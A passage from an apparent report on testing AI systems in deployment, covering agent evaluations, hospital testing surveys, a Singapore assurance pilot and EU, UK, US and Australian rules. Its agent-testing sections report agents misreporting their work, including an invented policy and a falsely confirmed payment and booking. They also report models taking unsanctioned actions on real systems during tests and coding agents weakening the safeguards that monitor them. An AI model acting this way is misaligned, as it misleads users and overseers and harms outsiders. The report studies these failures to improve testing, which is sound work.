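| The agent's account | Compare its closing message with the log | Every action it reports took place, and it left out no important change |

Telling an agent never to pay more than $50 makes a larger payment less likely, while a refund tool that rejects such payments prevents them. If the agent follows its instructions throughout the permission test, it never sends the tool a forbidden request, so testers don't learn whether the tool would reject one. They should therefore also send such a request to the tool directly.

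A missing file can be more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may act without it. In the exercise that Singapore AISI described in January 2026, one agent got an error when it tried to open the company's policy on sharing data. The agent made up a policy and followed it, but reported that it had read the real one.

### The Singapore and Korea exercise

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea later refined that exercise and tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, including preparing for new employees, handling refund requests and booking flights. The institutes wanted to know whether agents would mishandle sensitive information during ordinary work, when nobody was trying to trick them into leaking it. For example, an agent might retrieve more information than it needed or send it to the wrong person. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report the results in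 *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

Each institute built its own version of the tasks, mostly with local copies of common tools such as email and databases. One language model played the user and another graded the runs. For each task, the researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety, such as whether an email contained a password. The table combines the Korean institute's results for all 12 tasks, with 120 runs per agent.

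| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness criteria met | 86.8% | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| Safety criteria met, where tested | 85.5% | 95.1% | 81.3% |
| Safety criteria the run never tested | 8.3% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Runs that met every criterion tested | 17.5% | 33.3% | 22.5% |

The agents met most of the criteria but rarely all of them. Each run had about 11 criteria on average, so an agent that fails one criterion in seven will usually fail at least one per run. How much that matters depends on which one it fails, since a clumsy summary is a nuisance but including a password in an email may be a serious breach.

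Agents often completed tasks correctly but unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer asked a support agent for supplier information it was not authorised to disclose. In Singapore's runs, agents A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety rule every time. Agent B met 96.7% of the correctness criteria and all the safety criteria. A retailer that tested only whether agents solved customers' problems would have preferred A or C.

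Weak agents can look safe because they never reach the risky step. An agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it, so the researchers left untested safety criteria out of the safety score and counted them separately. In Korea's runs in the earlier exercise, one agent failed so early that 82% of its safety criteria were never tested. The grading model sometimes counted untested criteria as passed. One agent was supposed to summarise some problem reports and remove the sensitive parts, but it read only the titles. The model gave it credit for protecting the data, and a human reviewer ruled that the run had not tested this.

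Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. In a refund task, an agent noted in its written reasoning that the customer's profile contained internal risk flags that it should not reveal. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and recorded that it had kept them private. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and reported that the payment had gone through, although the page still showed the payment form. It added two flights to the user's calendar and said the booking was complete, so the user could have arrived at the airport without a ticket.

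Such cases are a good reason to judge agents by the logs and the resulting records rather than by their final messages. Reading long logs takes time, but a language model can do much of it if the criteria are specific. When people checked a tenth of the runs, the grading model agreed with them on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's.

The two institutes used the same tasks and tried to align their tests, but their scores differed. Depending on the agent and the set of tasks, 16.7% to 58.3% of runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore, compared with 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea. Agent B had the best correctness score in Singapore, while agent A had the best overall correctness score in Korea. A deployer choosing an agent for its accuracy could therefore have chosen differently depending on which institute's results it read.

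The simulated users also made errors. One made up a confirmation number and flight details when the agent asked for them, so the agent continued with a false booking. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the model playing the user began to act as the assistant, though it usually returned to its role after a few turns. Giving the simulated user more facts about its situation reduced these problems. The retailer should read some of the simulated conversations before it blames the agent for a failure.

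### Realistic tests and safe tests

A test with obviously artificial data may not show how an agent will behave in real use. Earlier joint tests used placeholder email addresses and implausible phone numbers, and agents tended to assume the situation was not real. More realistic data made this rare in the Singapore and Korea exercise. But when one agent could not open the booking website, it reasoned that it was in a test environment and made up a reservation.

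Connecting an agent to live services is the easiest way to make a test realistic, but it can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access during its tests of hacking ability. In 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's safeguards for its generally available models were switched off for the test. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

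A test environment can also be connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left one connected, and that models gained unauthorised access to real systems. When two organisations share a test, they should agree in writing which of them will isolate the environment, and someone should check that it is isolated before the first run.

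More ordinary evaluations have also affected outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or reached data it was not supposed to have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a copy of a website will not have all the faults and unexpected pages of the original.

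Agents can cause damage in daily use too. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, so it controlled their permissions. A deployer can lower this risk by denying agents permission to change the software that monitors them.

A retailer testing a refund agent faces a smaller version of the same choice, although the agent is far less dangerous than a model being tested for its hacking ability. A copy of the order database is safe to test on but may lack the odd records that cause mistakes, while a test on the live database might send messages to real customers. Even the Singapore and Korea exercise did not rely entirely on copies, because Slack, a workplace messaging service, was difficult to reproduce. The researchers connected the agents to a real workspace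 instead.

The retailer can get much of the realism at lower risk by granting permissions in stages:

1. The agent works on a copy of the database.
2. It reads live records but only proposes actions, which employees carry out or reject.
3. It acts on the live system for employees who pose as customers and whose orders the retailer has set up for the purpose.
4. It serves a small share of real customers, with a low limit on refunds.

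The limit on refunds should apply to the total as well as to each payment. If the only limit is $50 per refund, 100 wrong refunds before anyone notices could cost $5,000. Employees should keep approving actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or emailing a customer's details to a supplier, for longer than they approve refunds.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

A company can use a general-purpose assistant for so many tasks that losing it stops work across the company. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo received only an apparently automated email, which cited a breach of the usage policy without giving details, and could appeal only through an online form. Belo's employees lost access to important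 workflows and data, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Anthropic later restored the accounts, and NDTV reports that the suspension was a false positive.

Belo could not have predicted the decision by testing Claude's answers, because it came from the supplier's enforcement system and not from a fault in the work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* uses the case to illustrate how heavily integrators depend on a few model suppliers that they have little control over. A supplier can also replace a model for good commercial reasons, which calls for the retesting described earlier, but a suspension leaves the deployer no time to retest.

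A deployer can prepare by listing which tasks depend on the assistant, how long each could wait, and what staff would need to do it another way. This list is hard to complete because it has to include connections made by users, like the finance employee's Friday report. The deployer should also keep its instructions, skills and working files somewhere it can access without the supplier. It can then switch off the assistant for an afternoon to see which work stops.

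A second supplier offers more protection but adds to the testing. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and the second agent needs its own checks of permissions and tool failures. The retailer could run a few of its most important cases on the second agent every few months. A manual procedure for the few tasks that cannot wait may be cheaper for a company the size of Belo, as long as staff have practised it.

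## How much of this testing do organisations do, and what limits it?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models test at least some of them on their own patients. A *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) reports that 61% of the hospitals using them had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Nong uses "bias" to mean that a tool doesn't work for everyone. For example, it might work well for patients under 55 but not for older ones.

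### What the hospitals reported

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares hospitals' survey answers from two years. The survey asked what share of a hospital's predictive models had been evaluated on data from the hospital or its health system. Hospitals could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". The 2024 survey had a response rate of 51%, and 1,587 of the hospitals that responded used predictive models.

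| Hospitals that had evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Some or few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Most or all models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Some or few models after launch | Not asked | 20% |

Nong's figures are close to the "most or all" rows for 2023, so the other 39% apparently include hospitals that had tested only some of their models. In 2024, 82% of hospitals had checked at least a few models for accuracy and 15% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they had checked none.

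Fewer hospitals do every kind of check. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, but also counted hospitals that run models outside their record software. Among the hospitals using models, 46.7% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Another 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models.

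Independent hospitals test least. The table shows the share of hospitals in each group that had evaluated most or all of their models in 2024.

| Hospitals compared | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent / part of a hospital group | 41% / 76% | 31% / 62% |
| Government-owned / for-profit | 53% / 83% | 43% / 83% |
| Critical access (small and remote) / other | 59% / 74% | 47% / 60% |
| Rural / urban | 60% / 75% | 50% / 61% |
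| Other record software / the market leader's | 52% / 80% | 45% / 64% |

The gap between hospital groups and independent hospitals has widened. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate of accuracy checks rose from 66% to 76% in hospital groups but fell from 44% to 41% in independent hospitals. The table cannot show which hospital characteristic matters most because its categories overlap. For example, rural hospitals are often small as well.

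Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were also more likely to report local tests than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. But billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Among hospitals that used models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. Nong worries more about these uses than about clinical ones, because hospitals have stronger safeguards for clinical care. For example, if a hospital double-books patients whom a model expects to miss their appointments, those who show up may get only five minutes with a doctor.

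### What the surveys leave out

The surveys record whether hospitals tested their models, but not how well. A hospital that ran 50 old records through its deterioration alert can give the same answer as one that ran a six-month silent trial. The surveys had no questions about how many cases a hospital used, what it found or whether it ever rejected a product. One person, typically the chief information officer, usually answered for the whole hospital and may not have known what testing the radiology department did.

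The wording "data from your hospital or health system" also allows a hospital to count a test done at another hospital in its group. In each year, for-profit hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias (85%, then 83%), which may mean that a few large chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. A group-wide test can miss a local problem because a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, as the study of Epic's second sepsis model found.

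There are no comparable national testing rates yet for generative AI, which hospitals have adopted very quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey and found that 61% used generative AI within their record software, up from 31.5% a year earlier, and 77% used it in some form. Critical access hospitals were about as likely as others to adopt it, once the researchers allowed for other differences. Many hospitals with little experience of testing predictive models have therefore begun to use systems whose free-text output is harder to grade. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks about evaluating generative AI in its 2026 questionnaire, so national figures may follow.

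### The August 2026 reports

In *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey by KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large hospital group, 92% of the organisations said they evaluated outside companies' AI tools before deploying them. This contradicts the headline of Yesil Science's *Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First* (2026), one of several reports in August 2026, based on the survey, that health systems were adopting AI without the means to verify it.

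Only 11 of the 25 executives surveyed said they had a data platform or other environment for testing AI tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely*. Some organisations ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others ran small pilots or compared the AI's output with people's work. Some executives said testing was difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform or when they could not easily run it on their own data.

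Even if the 25 executives were a random sample, the margin of error on 11 out of 25 would be about 19 percentage points. UPMC also has an interest in the result because it promotes its own testing platform, Ahavi, alongside the findings. The survey is better evidence of how methods vary than of how many hospitals lack a test environment.

### The Singapore pilot

There is less evidence about companies and government agencies. The Australian and British guidance described earlier sets out what agencies should test but has no data on how many do. The most detailed evidence on companies comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched in February 2025. The pilot is a set of case studies rather than a survey, but it shows what testing costs and what hinders it.

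The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the UK, the US and Taiwan. Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff and five were for the public. A person reviewed the output in 12 of the 17. Sixteen were already live, but seven of those were only in a trial version or limited to selected users.

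Each application had to be live or intended for launch, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. The tests had to cover the whole application, not just the language model. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. Without them, the pilot cannot show how many applications passed or how serious their faults were.

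Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of combined work by the deployer and tester, over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. Teams spent so much of this time deciding what to test, and how, that they had little left for running the tests. Most teams used a few hundred test cases, though two testing firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

| Obstacle | Projects that reported it, out of 17 |
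|---|---|
| Finding or creating realistic test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited access to the application | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security rules | 5 |
| No detailed record of the steps inside the application | 4 |
| Getting enough time from subject experts | 4 |
| Different answers to the same input | 3 |

These obstacles can make each other worse. If confidentiality rules keep real records from the tester, someone has to create artificial ones, and an expert has to check that they are realistic. Ten testing firms used their own software platforms, which were difficult to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. In at least two projects, the deployer instead gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the application used for testing changes.

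Changi General Hospital's application shows why access to intermediate outputs matters. It extracts key facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up checks according to standard guidelines. The testing firm Softserve compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to find what the application should have recommended. With these two checks, testers could distinguish a misread report from a misapplied guideline. The hospital had past records to use, but experts had to add new labels before testing.

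Organisations that volunteer for a testing pilot are probably keener on testing than most, and many others would have no government agency to find them a tester. The participants asked for shared standards, an accreditation scheme for testing and more automation. IMDA's Starter Kit was a first response to these requests. The pilot's successor is the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

### Why the cost falls hardest on small organisations

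A test of 200 cases has the same margin of error whether the organisation handles 5,000 conversations a year or a million. Suppose testing a customer-service assistant takes 100 hours at $60 an hour (an invented rate), which comes to $6,000. That is 0.6 cents per conversation for a retailer with a million conversations a year, and $1.20 for a shop with 5,000. If the assistant saves the shop $1 per conversation, one full test costs more than the assistant saves in a year, and the shop may have to repeat the test if the supplier changes the model during that year.

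Small hospitals have the same problem and fewer patients to test on. About half of US acute care hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen argue that an independent bias audit may be beyond the expertise and resources of a small community hospital, which is more likely to buy a ready-made product and trust the vendor's assurances. They consider continuous monitoring one of the most expensive parts of the work.

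According to Nong, such hospitals can either use tools they cannot validate or avoid AI and miss whatever benefits it offers.

### What others can do for them

Palmieri and colleagues think it makes little sense for thousands of healthcare organisations to do all this work separately. Hospitals rely on state licences instead of examining every new doctor's medical knowledge from scratch, but AI has no equivalent licence. Small organisations could get help in four ways, none of which removes the need for some local testing.

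| Source of help | Work it can replace | Work that remains local |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing service | Measuring accuracy and bias across many kinds of patients or customers, and comparing products | Checking data feeds, setting thresholds and testing with staff |
| Outside testers | Building test software, creating difficult cases, and running and grading the tests | Deciding which failures matter, and supplying data, expected answers and access |
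| Supplier's evidence | Repeating the developer's general tests | Checking whether the tests match local conditions, and testing the local configuration |
| Common test sets | Writing general tests for offensive content, data leaks and known attacks | Writing cases from the organisation's own policies and records |

**Shared services.** Suppose ten small hospitals each contribute the records of ten patients who deteriorated. If the alert caught 80 of the 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, smaller than any one hospital could get from its own ten. The average could still hide a hospital where the alert works badly, but a hospital's own ten cases can reveal a serious fault. If the alert really catches 80% of such patients, the chance that it catches four or fewer out of ten is below 1%, so a hospital with that result should check for a broken data feed or a wrong setting.

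People disagree about who should run such a service. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration was sympathetic, but the Trump administration opposes the plan. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the concern is that an industry-dominated coalition could entrench the largest vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. This concern is a good reason to separate the laboratories from the companies whose products they test, but it doesn't make the shared work less useful.

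Nong points to another approach, the regional centres that helped poorly funded organisations adopt electronic health records. Similar centres could send staff to help a hospital run its own tests. This would cost more than a central laboratory's report, but it would also help with the tests that hospitals have to do locally.

An outside testing firm brings experience from other clients and has less reason than the deployer's own team to want the system to pass, but it still depends on the deployer's knowledge. For example, when the firm AIDX tested a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public agencies and utilities, the risks included offending local religious and racial sensitivities, which a general test for offensive content might miss. Deployers also need to understand the tester's measures. A "faithfulness" score may count claims that the source supports, or those it merely doesn't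 contradict, and an invented detail could pass under the second definition.

Some testing firms in the pilot did not want to disclose much about their methods, which makes it hard for a small buyer to judge their quality. Accreditation would help, provided it covers the quality of the tests as well as the firm's paperwork.

Evidence from suppliers is the cheapest help for most hospitals, because 80% of those that use predictive models get at least some of them from their record-software supplier. Nong sees rules requiring suppliers to share information about their tools as an important first step, since a hospital needs to know whether the developer's patients resembled its own. But suppliers want to sell their products, and Epic reported much better figures for its first sepsis model than the University of Michigan found. A small hospital could ask the supplier for results from similar hospitals,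 including the number of patients and false alarms, and for the names of customers it can call.

In the Singapore pilot, only five of the 17 projects used standard benchmarks. Testers used them to check for general risks such as offensive content, data leaks and security problems, but not to check answers drawn from a deployer's internal documents.

A small organisation can also reduce what it has to test by using fewer functions. If the shop's assistant cannot issue refunds or open customer records, the shop doesn't need the 300 forbidden refund requests or the 300 privacy attacks from the earlier test plan. It could check that those functions are off, then use its limited time to test the assistant on 100 questions from its own customers.

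## How do laws, standards and contracts divide the duties?

A small hospital has to know which tests it is responsible for, even if it gets help running them, and which it can expect from the alert's developer. Laws settle part of this, and standards and government policies settle more of it for some organisations. The contract between buyer and supplier has to cover the rest. The duties these create exist before anything goes wrong and are separate from compensation after a failure.

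### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides the duties in detail, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include medical-device law, so the hospital alert would probably be high-risk. The retailer's assistant is unlikely to be high-risk as long as it only handles orders and returns.

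A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. As Yorke summarises the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds that it set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which measures. The provider must also monitor the system after the sale, following a written plan. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for such plans.

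The Act lets the provider set the thresholds. The alert's developer might decide that catching 60% of deteriorating patients is enough. It would have to justify that figure as appropriate for a ward alert, but a hospital that wants 80% cannot rely on the Act to get it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties in full. A hospital that uses a high-risk alert must:

- follow the instructions for use;
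- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the alert's purpose;
- monitor the alert as the instructions describe, and inform the provider where relevant;
- suspend the alert, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk;
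- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

Nothing on this list expressly requires the hospital to measure the alert's accuracy on its own patients before using it. The closest duty concerns input data. A hospital could argue that it meets this duty by sending the alert complete and correct vital signs, even if it never finds out how many patients the alert misses. A stricter reading is also possible, because a hospital can hardly know whether its data are representative without comparing its patients with those the developer had in mind.

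Article 27 also requires an assessment of the system's effects on people's fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that public bodies and private companies providing public services have to complete it before first use and update it when circumstances change. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who will be affected, what the specific risks are, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if a risk materialises. The assessment helps an organisation prepare for a test, but can be completed without running the system. It also applies only to Annex III systems, so a hospital would not have to complete one for an alert that is high-risk only as a medical device.

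The duty to tell people about a system is similarly limited. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. A bank would therefore have to tell a customer about a high-risk credit-scoring system, but the article does not require deployers to tell a patient whose risk score comes from a medical device.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the retailer's assistant, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of understanding, but the amended version makes clear that they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

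### When a deployer becomes a provider

An organisation that buys a system can take on the provider's duties in three ways under Article 25. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, it does so if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies such a system. The European Commission's *Article 25* also lists changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

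| Change | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital sets the alert's threshold within the range in the instructions | It remains a deployer |
| The hospital offers the alert to other hospitals under its own name | It becomes the provider, though a contract may assign the duties differently |
| The hospital retrains the alert on its own patients in a way the developer never planned for | It may become the provider, if the change counts as substantial |
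| The retailer uses its customer-service assistant to shortlist job applicants | It becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system |

The third row is the hardest to judge. Epic's second sepsis model is meant to be trained locally, and a provider that includes such training in its original safety assessment would normally keep that role. But a hospital's engineers could become the provider of another product by making much the same change to it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

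The Act has no separate role for integrators. A firm that connects the alert to a hospital's records may be a supplier to the provider, a contractor working for the deployer, or a new provider if it changes the alert enough. If it is none of these, its duties come mainly from its contract. The lack of a separate role matters because, as earlier examples showed, a sound model can fail because of a setting or data conversion that belongs to neither the developer nor the hospital.

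When an organisation becomes the new provider of an AI system, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to give it enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing where relevant. Authorities can fine a company that refuses. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

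Suppose the retailer's human-resources department starts using the assistant to shortlist applicants, and the supplier has ruled out high-risk uses in its terms. The retailer must now carry out the tests and produce the documents that the Act requires of a provider, but this provision gives it no right to the information it needs to do so. The exception is fair to a supplier that never agreed to support recruitment. It also means that staff could, by typing a new kind of request, give the retailer duties it cannot fulfil.

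Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that any voluntary model terms for these agreements must be available free of charge. The requirement applies between the alert's developer and its suppliers, but not between the developer and the hospital, who have to negotiate their own arrangements.

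### The dates now in force

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, and the current timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the duty on staff's understanding of AI, and most of the bans on particular uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from those for high-risk systems |
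| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on providers' quality management. The developer of an alert therefore has no harmonised standard for how to measure accuracy or how many patients to include.

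The high-risk rules will apply to an alert that was on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. For systems used by public authorities, this exemption ends in 2030. A private hospital that buys an alert in 2027 may therefore never get the Act's protections for that product, and should write the duties it cares about into the contract.

The rules for medical products may change again. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, so that some of the provider's duties under the Act can be limited. This power covers testing, instructions and the value-chain rules in Article 25. It does not cover Article 26, so it gives hospitals no reason to expect lighter duties.

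### What British and EU documents ask for

Alongside the experiment with eight configurations, Yorke compared 19 UK and 18 EU documents on AI used by public officials or in public services. They included laws, guidance and recommendations that Yorke treated as current in late October 2026. Both sets of documents call for testing before use, monitoring, retesting after changes, and human review where the stakes are high.

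The UK documents stress that public bodies should check their own use of AI. The EU documents give providers substantial testing duties but let them choose the measures and decide what result is acceptable. The approaches differ partly because much of the UK material is guidance, while the EU's AI Act is a binding regulation for products and services across the economy.

The documents rarely set specific pass marks. One UK testing framework gives an example in which reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but departments do not have to use it. A guide from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The AI Act requires consistent performance, but the provision Yorke cites does not specify how often repeated answers must agree. An assistant that changed its answers to 5% of questions when they were repeated might therefore pass one organisation's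 test and fail another's.

A public body can also know less about a product in the UK than under the EU's AI Act. The UK's template for transparency records allows some bodies to leave the model's specification blank when they buy a ready-made tool. The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its accuracy. The buyer can compare this figure with its own results, although the figure may be based on users very different from its own.

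Yorke does not treat the freedom to choose measures as a fault. The people who know a task are often the best judges of which errors matter, and a single national pass mark for deterioration alerts, translation tools and benefits assessments would make little sense. But an organisation can also use that freedom to choose an easy test. To counter this, Yorke proposes a short record of the configuration, the cases tested and those left out, the errors, the person responsible and the results that would trigger further action. Nobody has yet tested whether such records improve decisions.

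The comparison covers the duties set out in the documents, not what organisations do in practice. An AI tool helped to sort the passages, and Yorke checked each entry against its source. The documents contain promises of training and support but no evidence that public bodies have enough staff to carry out the checks.

### Two safety standards for one hospital system

The health service in England divides the duties for its software more evenly. One standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers of health IT, and another, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that deploy it. Under the 2018 versions, each party must keep a log of hazards, write a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

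Suppose the alert's screen could show an old score after the feed of vital signs fails. The manufacturer enters this hazard in its log and adds a warning that appears when the data are out of date. The hospital enters the same hazard in its own log, checks that the warning appears on its screens, and decides how nurses will assess patients without the score. If the manufacturer's log lists "staff training" as the control for a hazard, the hospital can see that it is responsible for that training.

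This pairing makes it harder for either party to assume the other has dealt with a problem. It also covers connections and working practices, which a test of the model's accuracy leaves out. But the standards were written for health software in general. They require the hospital to manage hazards but don't prescribe a silent trial, a number of patients or a minimum accuracy.

### The UK's National Commission

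The UK's rules for medical AI may soon change. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission on them in September 2025. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later.

In the main proposal of MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would start under close supervision and strict limits, and receive fuller authorisation after performing well in real use. The document compares this to the "L-plates" on a learner driver's car. The commission also wants continuous monitoring while a device is in service, a public way to look up safety information about each product, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

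Staged authorisation would make national approval more like the staged launch that a careful hospital already uses. It would also make the regulator depend on hospitals for evidence from real use. Developers need a hospital's records to count missed patients, and the hospital needs staff to review those records to supply good evidence. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale required.

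According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's brief included device safety, accountability and how organisations govern their use of AI. Its recommendations are advisory and do not bind suppliers or hospitals. When they were published, the government promised a separate response on how it and its partners would act on them.

### Government users in the United States and Australia

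The US federal government requires its own agencies to test some AI systems. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including tests before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and training for the people who use the system.

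The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI products they buy, even without access to the model, code or data. They can, for example, send the system questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements in writing. The rules apply to federal hospitals for veterans but not to private hospitals or retailers.

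Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) is more specific about users. It says government agencies must run acceptance tests with a diverse range of end users, in the settings where those people work and in realistic scenarios. An agency that asked only its technical staff to try a new system in a meeting room would not meet this criterion. The DTA recommends thorough regression testing after changes but marks it "should" instead of "must", although it warns that the usual software tests are insufficient for AI.

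| Rules | Who tests | What they require in the setting of use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | Suitable input data, competent oversight and monitoring by the deployer |
| English health standards | Manufacturer and deploying organisation | A hazard log and safety report for the local installation |
| US memorandum, high-impact AI | The federal agency | Testing before use, even without access to the model |
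| Australian criteria | The government agency | Acceptance tests with diverse users where they work |

The Australian criterion comes closest to user-context testing as this report uses the term, but the agency decides how many people to include and what counts as a pass. An agency could meet the criterion as worded by testing with ten users and learn very little about rare mistakes.

### What a contract can add

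Contracts are the main way for a hospital to get test access that the law does not give it. The Norwegian advice to include tests, responsibilities and acceptable errors in the agreement is a good start, but a hospital also needs the means to carry out the tests. Before it signs, it could ask the alert's developer for:

- a test copy, or a run of the alert on the hospital's past records;
- pass marks for the acceptance test, and the right to withdraw if the alert fails;
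- 60 days' notice of updates, with the old and new versions running side by side;
- readable logs of inputs, scores and software versions;
- a named contact who must respond to a dangerous fault within an hour;
- help with moving to another product if the developer withdraws the alert.

The numbers are only examples. Each item has a cost, and a developer with hundreds of customers will not want hundreds of different update schedules. A group of small hospitals could negotiate one set of terms and split the cost of checking that the developer follows them.

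The contract should describe work that someone can verify. For example, the developer could promise that the alert will catch at least 80 of 100 deteriorating patients in an agreed set of records, with no more than a stated number of false alarms. A promise that the alert will be "accurate" is too vague to test, so the parties could end up arguing over whether it was met. The developer will reasonably want conditions in return, such as the hospital sending vital signs within five minutes and reporting changes to its laboratory tests.

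Delegating a task does not remove a legal duty. The hospital can pay the developer to track the alert's performance, but as the deployer it still has to monitor how the alert is used and act on any risk it finds, so someone at the hospital has to read the developer's reports.

A large AI company is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for one shop's assistant, so the retailer may have to accept short notice of model changes. The retailer has more influence over the firm it hires to build the assistant. Its contract with that firm can require the refund limit, the test database, the failure tests and a handover of all the instructions, so that the retailer will at least know how its assistant works if the firm later closes.

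### Responsibility matrices

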